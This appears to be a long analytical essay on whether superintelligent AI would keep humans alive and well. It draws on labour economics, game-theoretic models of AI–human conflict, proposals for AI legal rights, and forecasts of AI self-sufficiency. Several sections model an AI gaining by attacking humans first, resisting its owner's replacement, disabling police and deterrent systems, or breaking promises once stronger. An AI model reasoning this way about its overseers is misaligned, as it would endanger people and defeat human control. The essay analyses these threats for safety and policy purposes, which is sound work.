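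In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long. Some workers starve, labour becomes scarcer, and wages recover. With AGI, the supply of labour wouldn't shrink in the same way, because machines could keep working for less than it costs to feed a person. Wages could then fall to the cost of running a machine. Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and about a two in three chance within 100, though he doesn't derive these figures from the formula.

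Restrepo and Barnett disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they start from different assumptions. Wages hold up in Restrepo's analysis because machines don't take anything people need, while they collapse in Barnett's because machines and people need the same land. Barnett's assumption is closer to conditions on Earth, at least while the machines are there too.

### Opportunity costs and capital income

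One reply to Barnett is that AI labour is never free, because a computer doing one job can't do another at the same time. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024). Suppose some amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour of medical work or $2,000 in an hour of electrical engineering, while a human doctor could produce only $200 in an hour of medical work. It would then make sense to use the computing power for engineering and have the human doctor treat the patient.

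Smith thinks that cheaper computing wouldn't change this, because more AI would make society richer, richer people would want more from AI, and the value of its best use would rise. But if engineering paid 2,000 dollars, people would keep building computers until the engineering was done and some of the new machines were free to see patients. The value of an hour of AI work can't stay far above the cost of providing another hour. Smith's argument therefore depends on something that keeps computers scarce without also making life expensive for people.

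Smith recognises that his argument depends on a limit specific to AI. Chip factories might provide one, since the cost of building a factory has tended to double every four years. Energy wouldn't, because people need it too. If anyone could get more AI by putting in more energy, Smith says, it might become profitable to starve people to run computers. He points to the late nineteenth century, when growing cash crops in India is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he presented it as a case for laws that limit how much land and energy data centres can use.

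The other reply is that people don't need wages if they have other income. Someone who owned shares in AI companies or rented land to machines could live well without working. Restrepo also relies on this reply. He argues that if land or energy stayed scarce, the combined income from wages and those resources would still rise, and that people own these resources just as they own their labour. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare for a similar reason, citing investments, government welfare and charity as sources of income, but he warns that people might lose their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution.

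Both replies assume that property rights hold. A shareholder has an income only as long as the company has to pay dividends. The human doctor in Smith's example can keep seeing patients only if nobody takes the land that grows her food, and the law on data centres would need a government able to enforce it. Smith says his essay assumes humans own AI, and he worries that AI might one day demand to own itself. The economic models describe what people could earn if a superintelligence obeyed the rules, but they don't address whether it would.

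### What happened to the horses

Like every worker, horses have a comparative advantage in something, but this didn't save their jobs. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. By 1956, about 49% of the horses and mules leaving farms each year were made into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

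Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode calculate in *Reshaping the Landscape* that between 1880 and 1920, farm horses and mules ate the output of about 22% of the cropland that American farmers harvested. Draft animals in cities and mines ate the output of another 5%. At the peak in 1915, feeding all these animals took about 93 million acres. A farmer who switched to a tractor could use the land that had fed his animals for something else, and the tractor was often cheaper to run. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the South in which replacing mules with tractors cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some tasks.

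The earlier history of horses also gives reason to doubt that human work will survive just because it always has. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that the number of horses per person in England, and later in the United States, held steady or rose for some 600 years before 1900. People repeatedly predicted that new technology would do away with horses, and they were wrong. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the same prediction would have come true within a few decades.

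Humans differ from horses in important ways, though. *What About The Horses?* (2025) by Maxwell Tabarrok takes up the comparison, following up on his post arguing that AGI would not make human labour worthless. An online discussion of *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* lists three differences: AI is a less perfect substitute for people than engines were for horses, people can use new technology and capital, and people own the AI.

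The first difference may hold for many years, but a superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, and it could presumably build robots to do physical work. The second has made workers far more productive in the past, since a person can drive a tractor and a horse can't. But if a machine could drive the tractor better, giving it to a person would waste the tractor. The third is the strongest. Horses never owned the 93 million acres that fed them, so they had nothing else to live on when their work lost its value. People do own land and companies, which would help them for as long as they could keep that property.

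The economist Brian Albrecht adds a fourth difference in *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026). When machines make something cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, and so far that has tended to be services that other people provide. Human labour would become worthless only if none of anyone's spending reached a human worker. Suppose AI took over 85% of the economy, and workers still received 30% of the spending on the rest, such as elder care and live performance. Labour's share of the economy would be at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, which could be a lot of money in a very rich economy.

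Albrecht also cites experiments in which human-made art gained 44% in value when buyers knew that others couldn't have it, compared with 21% for AI-made art. The economist Philip Trammell doubts that such preferences would keep human workers' share up in the long run, because AI would keep inventing new products that compete with theirs.

Demand for human work depends on who does the spending. Restaurants and concerts employ people because their customers are people with money. If a superintelligence controlled most of the income, it would decide where any savings were spent. If it were indifferent to humans, it wouldn't pay extra for a human violinist. People could still hire human violinists, but only with whatever property the machine had left them.

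Some horses are still around. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* suggests that people keep them because their former usefulness influenced human values, and people now enjoy riding. These horses are alive because their owners like having them, not because of the usefulness that supported 26 million horses in 1920.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, argues against a common comparison, that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with people just as people don't trade with ants. She thinks ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for and couldn't get by stealing from them, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or carrying glue to a crack.

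She guesses that a colony of a million ants would work for five dollars a day. The ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around three dollars if they accepted sugar, and she allows something extra to tempt them away from foraging. Since a colony of meat ants can strip an animal carcass in a few weeks, she calculates that a million ants could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria every day. A human cleaner charges about 35 dollars an hour.

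People don't hire ants because they can't explain the job or the pay to them. Grace adds that ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. A superintelligence, by contrast, could talk to people, and they could understand an offer and remember what they had agreed to.

Grace is right that the ant comparison gives no reason to expect trade with a superintelligence to fail for lack of communication. But being able to communicate wasn't enough to keep horses in work. People could direct them, and for centuries fed them in return for their labor, until something cheaper came along. Ants could also earn their upkeep much more easily than people could, because they can live in the walls on crumbs, while people need farmland and a planet at the right temperature. The talking ants Grace imagines would be valuable because they can do things that people can't. She concedes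 that people may eventually have no such skills to offer, and that they would then be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to us.

Even then, she points out, people could offer to get out of the way. If householders could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, both sides would gain, because killing ants takes effort. A superintelligence might similarly offer people something to move off land it wanted. But it would offer no more than the resources it would need to remove them by force, which might be few. People would also need somewhere to go, as the ants have the garden. They could move to the next valley to make way for a data centre, but moving wouldn't help if a swarm blocked the Sun.

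## Whether bargains and laws could keep the peace

Two parties who could gain from a trade may still not make one if either expects the other to cheat. Grace's householder, for example, could offer the ants honey in the garden, wait until they had all left the kitchen, and then poison them. Courts usually deal with this problem between people, but with a superintelligence, much would depend on what each side could gain by breaking its word and how the other could respond.

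### The prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe a buyer and a seller who have no court to enforce their deal. (Peter Salib is a law professor and Simon Goldstein a philosopher.) The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Seller delivers | Seller keeps the goods |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer doesn't pay | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

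If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 5 by not paying and 3 by paying. If the seller doesn't deliver, the buyer gets 1 by not paying and 0 by paying. So whatever the seller does, the buyer does better by not paying, and the seller likewise does better by not delivering. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The usual way out is to deal more than once. Suppose that each side is honest until the other cheats, and that after that neither is ever honest again. Let $\delta$ be the weight each gives to the next round compared with this one. It is less than 1 if they are impatient or if there might not be a next round. Write $T$ for the 5 that a cheat gets from an honest partner, $R$ for the 3 that each gets from an honest deal, and $P$ for the 1 that each gets when both cheat. Honesty brings in $R$ every round, or $R/(1-\delta)$ in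 total. Cheating brings in $T$ once and $P$ from then on, or $T + \delta P/(1-\delta)$. Honesty is at least as good if

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

If the two aren't impatient, an even chance of meeting again is enough.

This works only if the victim survives to retaliate. Suppose one side could kill the other and keep its property. The attacker might then collect 5 in every later round instead of 1. $P$ in the formula becomes 5, the denominator becomes zero, and no $\delta$ is high enough. Patience doesn't help, because a patient attacker also cares more about its future gains from the attack.

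### Why attacking pays under present law

Salib and Goldstein think humans and advanced AI systems would face a prisoner's dilemma of this more dangerous kind. The law treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it. If the system shared 40% of its owner's goals, the owner would gain by replacing it with one that shared 80%. The system would have a reason to resist, as Omohundro's chess robot did. The police and the government would side with the owner, so the system would have a reason to disable them too.

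In the model, each side either attacks, which means trying to remove the other's power for good, or ignores the other and gets on with its own business. The AI's payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Salib and Goldstein use illustrative payoffs for an AI and humans who each choose whether to attack the other. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Threatening the AI with legal punishment wouldn't change this, because it already expects its owner to delete it.

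The result depends on assuming that a surprise attack yields more than peace. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft forum post, changes the payoffs to describe an AI that already relies on people. If the AI only manages systems such as supply chains and power grids, the post gives it 4,000 for a surprise attack and 3,500 for peace, so it still attacks. If it needs people to maintain and expand its data centres, it gets 3,000 for a surprise attack and 4,000 for peace. It would then prefer to leave humans alone as long as it expected them to do the same. These numbers are also invented, but they suggest that an AI's dependence on people could remove the dilemma without a change in the law, for as long as the dependence lasted.

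### A right not to be harmed

One possible remedy is to give AI systems a legal right not to be deleted or forcibly given new goals. Their owners could still make them work all day on human projects. Salib and Goldstein model the result like this, again with the AI's payoff first:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

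An AI that expects exploitation now does better by obeying, and humans do better by exploiting an obedient AI than by leaving it alone. Nobody attacks, so this looks like progress. But if humans became kinder and left the AI alone, it would get 5,000 by attacking them. (That is partly a result of how the model defines the options. "Ignoring" the AI leaves humans undefended, and real people could treat an AI well without dropping their guard.)

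The peace also depends on the exact payoffs. The AI must get more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, but no division could satisfy them both.

The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Humans lose whatever the right gives the AI, so the more generous the right is, the more they would gain by repealing it. If the AI expected them to repeal it eventually, it would have the same incentives as it had without the right.

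### Contracts, property and the right to sue

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights that companies already have. An AI could own property, make contracts that courts would enforce, and sue people who damaged it or its belongings. It needs all three, because a contract is of little use to an AI if someone can confiscate what it earns, and an offer from someone who could destroy it without penalty is more like a threat.

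The proposal relies on ordinary deals rather than a contract not to exterminate each other, which would be useless because the victim would have no court left to sue in. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing power to use as it likes, and then make more such deals. If either side broke a deal, a court could make it pay compensation, so honest dealing would be worth 3 to each side and cheating only 2.

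One deal worth 3 is nothing next to the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can make many deals and only one such attack. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, and the table becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

Neither side any longer gains by attacking a partner that trades, but attacking is still the better choice against one that attacks, so each side has to expect peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant AIs the rights before any AI is dangerous. Humans would then be giving up labor they could have forced AIs to do, which would be some evidence that they meant to keep the peace.

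The model makes peace look safer than it is, in part because a player that attacks gets 5,000 in total, whether it attacks at once or after a thousand profitable deals. An AI that attacks late therefore loses the value of everything it earned earlier, which is hard to justify. If it had already used the computing power it bought, attacking the seller wouldn't undo that.

The article's appendix has a three-round version in which each honest deal is worth 4 and a surprise attack is worth 10. Three deals are worth 12, more than the 10 from an attack. But if the AI could keep its earlier earnings, it could make two deals, attack in the third round and finish with 18. Humans could do the same. Each side would then want to strike first, and if both reasoned backwards from the last round, they would attack in round one.

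Salib and Goldstein avoid a known last round by assuming that trade has no fixed end. The outcome then depends on how much the AI expects to gain from future deals. They ignore impatience and say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But no number of deals would be enough if the AI were too impatient. An endless series of deals worth 3 each has a total value of $3/(1-\delta)$, which reaches 5,000 only if $\delta$ is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, infinitely many deals would be worth just 3,000. If the two sides made one deal a day, peace would require the AI to discount the future by less than about 20% a year. If they made one a year, the discount rate would have to be less than 0.06%.

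In the model, the gains from attacking are also a fixed sum, while the gains from trade keep growing. But an AI that won could keep earning from the land, energy and factories it seized. Whether it gained more by attacking than by trading would depend on the upkeep condition from the previous section, and a legal right to sign contracts can't ensure that people meet that condition. Salib and Goldstein accept that once the AI has bought the resources it wants, their proposal works only as long as human labour is worth something to it.

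They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. This is good evidence that commerce can restrain groups that might otherwise fight. But these groups are all human, need similar things and can seriously harm one another, so we can learn little from the findings about a partner that people can't hurt.

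### How capable an AI the argument covers

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AI systems of "moderate power", meaning roughly human-level ability with a wide margin on either side. People can already control weaker systems. They write "We are dead either way" about systems of high power, which could reliably overpower humanity.

A superintelligence as usually pictured, then, would be too capable for these rights to help. Salib and Goldstein don't quite accept this. They think an AI could be far more intelligent than people and still find a war risky or expensive, or have better uses for its computing power than the jobs people could do for it. It would have to be close to omnipotent, they think, before it had no reason to cooperate.

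It seems an AI would not need anything like omnipotence to be better off without people. It would need only to defeat them with few losses and to have a better use for their land and energy. Salib and Goldstein share Smith's worry that people might starve if AI ran short of energy, though they hope that a very capable AI would invent fusion reactors and be limited by chips instead.

### War as a failed bargain

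The political scientist James Fearon asked in a 1995 paper, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, why rational states ever fight. War destroys things, so there should always be some way to divide what is at stake that both sides would prefer to fighting. If one country had an 80% chance of winning, it could take a correspondingly large share, and both would avoid the war's destruction. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises Fearon's two main explanations. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to keeping an agreement.

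We can apply this to humans and an AI with some made-up numbers. Let the resources at stake add up to 1. The AI would win a war with probability $p$ and take everything, but the war would cost it $c$, so it expects $p - c$ from fighting. Peace adds gains $g$ from trade, which makes $1 + g$ to divide. The AI will accept no less than it could expect from war, so the most that humans can keep is

$$(1+g) - (p-c) = 1 - p + c + g$$

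| | $p$ | $c$ | $g$ | Most that humans can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched AI | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Much stronger AI | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 | About 2% |

These are upper limits, and an AI that negotiated well would leave humans with less. The least humans would accept is what they could expect from fighting. If a war did as much damage to humans as to the AI, that minimum would be 20% in the first case and nothing in the second.

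Even 2% could be plenty, since 2% of the Sun's output is more than 40 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. If the AI were certain to win ($p = 1$), humans could still keep up to $c + g$. Greenblatt estimates that leaving Earth intact would mean giving up less than a billionth of what an AI could eventually reach. A war that delayed its expansion by a month would set it back about as much as waiting a month for Earth's sake. So an AI might make concessions to avoid even a war it was sure to win, if people could make the war slow or messy enough.

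People could try to increase $c$. Salib and Goldstein suggest an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI took over, which would hurt the AI much more than it hurt people. If this raised $c$ from 0.01 to 0.1 in the second case, the largest share humans could keep would rise from about 2% to about 11%. But the AI would have a strong reason to find and disable the system first.

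A reader commenting on *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a post introducing a paper by Goldstein, objects that working out how ants might negotiate with humans would be a small part of the ants' survival problem. The formula partly supports this objection. Negotiating skill only affects where the two sides settle between the least and the most that humans can get, and these limits are nearly equal if $p$ is close to 1 and $c$ and $g$ are close to zero.

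### The problem of promising

In a commitment problem, a deal would benefit both sides, but one of them can't credibly promise to keep it later. An AI that is still growing creates this problem. Suppose it is evenly matched with humans today but will become the much stronger AI of the second case. Humans could keep as much as 90% for now. Once the AI had grown, it could reopen the deal and leave them with 2% at most, and they couldn't stop it.

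If humans fought today, they could expect 20%. Suppose that if they waited, they would keep the full 90% until the AI outgrew them and 2% afterwards. Waiting would then be better only if the years before the AI outgrew them made up more than about a fifth of everything they cared about. People who cared mainly about the next few decades might wait if the AI grew slowly, but those who cared about humanity's long-term future might prefer to attack at once.

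A war now would also harm the AI. It would rather promise humans 25% forever and keep the rest, and humans would accept this if they believed it. But once the AI is much stronger, it will have no reason to keep its promise, and both sides can already see this. The AI therefore has to fear that humans will strike while they still can, which gives it a reason to strike first.

Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. They argue that contracts avoid the trap because trade makes both sides richer. Trade does give humans more to lose by attacking early, but the 90% in this example already includes the gains from trade, and the trap remains. In the article's own terms, peace holds only as long as the AI expects well over a thousand more worthwhile deals. If both sides can foresee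 when the AI will stop expecting that many, they have reason to act before then.

Goldstein (2025) looks at the causes of such a war in more detail in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper about AI with broadly human capabilities. He expects AI systems to gain power in sudden jumps, leaving little time to renegotiate. He also thinks the two sides would often misjudge each other, because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to understand how they work. A war could also be hard to limit. Human armies can agree to spare cities or respect a border because each side has cities and territory of its own. An AI may have neither, so there would be no obvious limit for both sides to observe.

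One of Goldstein's remedies, capping how fast AI systems improve, addresses the commitment problem most directly. If the balance of power stayed the same, neither side would need to fear a worse bargain later. But humans would have to impose the cap while they were still strong enough to enforce it, and every company and government would have to observe it.

AI systems might find it easier to exchange binding promises with one another than with humans. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, agents restrict their own future choices before they negotiate, for instance by handing their remaining decisions to a successor, and try to let the other side verify this. Two AI systems that could read each other's code might be able to verify such restrictions. Humans have no readable code to offer, and might not be able to tell whether an AI's code did what the AI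 claimed.

### Property rules among AI systems

Another argument for expecting peace doesn't require humans to be strong or useful. If there were many AI systems with different goals, they would need rules about who owned what, or they would waste their resources fighting. If they took everything humans owned, any one of them might be next, so each might spend more on defending itself and less on investment. To avoid this, the systems might respect everyone's property, including people's.

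Young workers could vote to confiscate the savings of the old, but they expect to be old one day and want their own savings to be safe. An AI system doesn't expect to become human, so if the rule were "take only from humans", it would have little reason to see itself as the next victim. AI systems could keep strict property rules among themselves and leave people out, as Hume thought humans would leave out rational creatures too weak to resist them. The Europeans who took land from Native Americans kept property laws among themselves while doing so.

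The argument would be stronger if taking from humans also hurt AI systems. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants who had lent them money couldn't get it back and became reluctant to do business with Portugal. Portugal's trade suffered, but the Inquisition carried on.

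If AI systems lent money to people, or owned companies jointly with them, confiscating human property would be similarly messy. But the systems could agree to honour one another's claims and cancel only humans' claims, which would be fairly simple if computers kept the records. They would have less reason to do this if the line between humans and machines were blurred, for example because many people had partly merged with computers. The same is true if some AI systems were much weaker than the rest and feared losing their rights next. The weaker systems might defend human property to avoid setting a precedent, though it isn't clear that they could win.

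### Deals with AI systems and the loss of human power

Recent proposals for making deals with AI systems differ on how much of human society the systems should join. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have contracts, property and access to the courts as soon as the systems can use these for their own benefit. They take no firm position on votes, which they think may mostly serve to divide up public money. Writing alone, Goldstein recommends letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, as one way to make war less likely. Both proposals would put some limit on how AI systems improve themselves. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely, since a population that could double by copying files would soon outnumber people.

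One objection is that such rights would speed up the loss of human power. An AI that could earn and keep money could buy more computers, political influence or weapons. It might trade peacefully until it was strong enough to win easily, and then attack.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would rarely make this worse. Humans could still control weak systems, and overwhelmingly strong ones could win without any rights. Moderately powerful systems attack at once in the model if they have no rights, so at worst rights would delay a war that was coming anyway. Salib and Goldstein admit, though, that humans might have had some chance of winning the earlier war and none of winning the later one. To prevent the later war, they would attach duties to the rights. AI systems would have to keep records of how they used their computing power, and the law would forbid them to buy weapons or improve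 themselves without human oversight. Courts would set fines by how much a violation helped an AI towards overwhelming power, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. Fines could deter an AI that owned property because it would have something to lose.

The reply works only if a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack immediately. Such an AI might instead obey, because it wasn't sure of winning or because its goals were close enough to its owner's. Giving it money and legal protection could then create a new danger. The claim about weak systems is also nearly true by definition, because Salib and Goldstein would probably not count an AI as weak if it needed only some extra resources to become dangerous.

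Their model also counts only an attack as a failure, and humans could lose their power without one. Even if every contract between people and AI systems were voluntary and left both sides better off, the AI systems could save more, invest better and work for less until they owned nearly everything. People might be richer than they are now but have no say in what happened next. The rules against AI systems buying weapons or political influence would be hardest to enforce at that point, because governments would depend on the AI systems for most of their taxes.

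## Thresholds after which a superintelligence no longer needs humans

Bargains and laws protect people only while an AI system needs something they supply or is vulnerable to something they could do. Since the 1960s, futurists have tried to predict when machines would overtake humanity. Most of their predictions are about how intelligent the machines will be. We can't tell from this when people would lose their leverage, because a machine could outthink everyone alive and still depend on people to replace its cooling pumps.

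### Intelligence explosions and singularities

The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could do the same in turn. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

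Whether improvement would really run away depends on how quickly research gets harder. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reduces the matter largely to one question: if the number of chips stayed the same, would doubling the research effort at least double the quality of AI algorithms? Suppose that doubling the effort multiplies quality by $2^r$. Better algorithms let the same chips do more research, which improves the algorithms again by a factor of $2^{r^2}$, and so on. If $r$ is less than 1, one doubling of effort eventually multiplies quality by

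$$2^{\,r+r^2+r^3+\dots} = 2^{\,r/(1-r)}$$

At $r = 0.5$ that is a factor of 2, and at $r = 0.8$ it is a factor of 16. If $r$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the improvement would continue until something else stopped it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected change after that point to be so fast that existing ways of predicting the future would be useless. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from a computer alone, but also that networks of computers and their users might "wake up" together, or that people might enhance their own minds. He argued that I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

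The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029, a prediction he told Science Friday he first made in 1999, and he expects the Singularity around 2045. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he defines the Singularity more specifically than Vinge did, as the point at which people merge with AI by connecting their brains to extra layers of artificial neurons. He bases the dates on the falling price of computing. When he wrote the book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. This trend does not measure whether machines can do without the people who build and power them.

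Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a threshold of power. An agent has one if its technology and other advantages are enough for it to dominate the world completely. As the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, what is enough depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not today. Dominating the world can also be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

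Intelligence is only one way to get such an advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers debated the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men. The Spaniards had better weapons, took rulers hostage, recruited many local allies and brought diseases to which they were immune, but they weren't more intelligent than their opponents. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky likewise argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they came to outnumber people and control more resources.

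### Five thresholds for how AI would treat people

Mohseni gives a condition for when human leverage is enough. Suppose an AI doesn't care about people. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of its output that it could keep up without their cooperation, and let $\gamma$ be the damage they could do to it, as a fraction of the most it could produce. Let $x_h$ be the share of resources people need to live as well as they did before AI. The AI will leave them more than that share only if

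$$x_h < (1-\theta) + \gamma$$

The AI's capability affects this condition only indirectly. A more capable AI would probably need people less, and the same amount of damage would be a smaller fraction of what it could produce.

In Mohseni's numerical example, if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. An AI that could produce 85% of its potential output without people might agree to leave them that tenth, but one that could produce 95% would refuse unless people could also do damage worth more than 5% of that output. So people could end up worse off than before AI even while the AI still needed them a little.

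Five thresholds seem to matter most for how an AI would treat people:

| Once an AI... | It fears what humans could do | It needs human labour | It gains from trading with humans | It cares about humans, or another party protects them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can do serious harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it did before |
| is too strong for humans to stop | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | If it did before |
| is self-sufficient | Somewhat | No | Sometimes | If it did before |
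| can make better partners from the same resources | A little | No | Hardly ever | If it did before |
| builds at the scale of the solar system | Hardly at all | No | Hardly ever | If it did before |

An AI could do serious harm without being able to win a conflict, for instance by causing a disaster that also destroyed the power stations it depended on. At that stage people could still switch it off or retaliate.

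People who could no longer stop a superintelligence could still refuse to work. Thompson argues that even humans with nowhere to flee could threaten to produce only enough for their own subsistence, which would make robbing them unprofitable. But this threat would stop working once the AI was self-sufficient, because it would no longer need what they produce.

A self-sufficient AI might still hire people for work they did cheaply, but only until a machine could do more with the same land and energy. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* explores a world in which AI can do everything the most productive humans can with the same energy. A worker in that world would fail the upkeep condition even while earning the wage Restrepo's model predicts.

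An AI building at the scale of the solar system would have even less to fear from people, and its solar collectors could darken Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests an international agreement to postpone sending probes beyond the solar system, to allow time to decide how to govern space settlement. People would need to adopt such a rule well before this stage, while they could still enforce it.

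An AI might not cross the thresholds in this order. It could do nearly every job more cheaply than people and still need a few people for the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that people could use AI to seize a country or a company before AI could seize power for itself, because those people would already have some power. Most people might then lose their leverage to other humans before losing it to AI.

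### What self-sufficiency would take

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defined a population of AI systems as self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. This requires physical equipment as well as ability. An AI that could run a power station through robots would still depend on humans if there weren't enough robots. Cotra doubts that the gap between having the ability and having the equipment would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies would hurry to automate their supply chain.

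She and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed the idea in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) and disagreed about nearly every part of the chain.

Chips start as very pure quartz from specialised mines. Factories turn the quartz into silicon wafers and etch circuits into them with lithography machines. Lee suspects that most routine work in these factories is already automated, and that people are there largely to deal with faults. Much of what they know isn't written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the workers' knowledge because making more chips would be very profitable, and that a capable enough AI could learn from textbooks and its own mistakes.

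Power would be a more urgent problem. The AI would stop running if the electricity failed, so robots would have to maintain the grid and the power stations from the first day without humans. Later they would have to build new power stations and find new sources of fuel or materials as the old ones ran out. A severe geomagnetic storm could destroy the whole machine population if the machines hadn't prepared for one.

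Mining is difficult to automate fully because the work is scattered. A robot might do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, but the remaining 1% needs a person there. Lee makes the same point about climbing telephone poles and pulling cables through crawl spaces. He expects companies to keep using cheap, specialised robots with a person nearby, which would save most of the labour but leave the system dependent on people.

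All these jobs involve repair, and the robots would need repairing too. Lee doesn't think current humanoid robots come close to matching human hands, which have many touch sensors and fine control of force. The robots are also expensive, run down their batteries quickly and wear out, while a human body can work for decades. Cotra suspects that their main weakness is poor control software, which better AI could fix. Lee and Cotra agree that the things to watch are the number of humanoid robots and their cost, performance and ease of repair.

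Cotra says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though the robots aren't yet very useful. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made ten million in about ten years and a billion in about seventeen. But if each robot wore out after a week, keeping ten million at work would take 520 million new ones a year. So durability could matter as much as production growth.

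Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He bases this partly on his reporting about sidewalk delivery robots, which had worked well enough six years earlier that he expected them to spread everywhere, but they still hadn't. That is good evidence that working robots can spread slowly, but making more AI chips would be more profitable than delivering lunch, so the comparison seems less convincing for chip factories than for work in crawl spaces.

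Superintelligent systems might have alternatives to robots. Cotra thinks they could direct laboratory work that leads to tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological and made from common elements. That would bypass most of the supply chain. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find something like this, but thinks it could take decades.

### Needing some people but not humanity

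Until AI is self-sufficient, killing everyone would also destroy the AI. But as Cotra points out, AI systems might take over the world while they still need people for physical work. Luisa Rodriguez's introduction to an interview with forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a possible intermediate step where superintelligent systems coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones.

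Cotra thinks the number of people a superintelligence needs could fall to thousands well before it reached zero, while Lee expects an AI-run society to need tens of millions. The difference matters a great deal because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might find enough volunteers, or force enough people to work, and its need for them would not make the rest of humanity any safer.

Even indispensable work doesn't always bring bargaining power. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups could supply what an AI needs, they would undercut one another until each got no more than it would have had without a deal. The workers with phones would be in this position, because almost anyone could replace them. If no one else knew how to keep a chip factory running, its engineers could demand much more, though perhaps only for themselves.

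### Measures and forecasts in 2026

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days using its previous set of tasks. Much of the difference came from the new tasks, on which some older models did worse and some recent ones did better.

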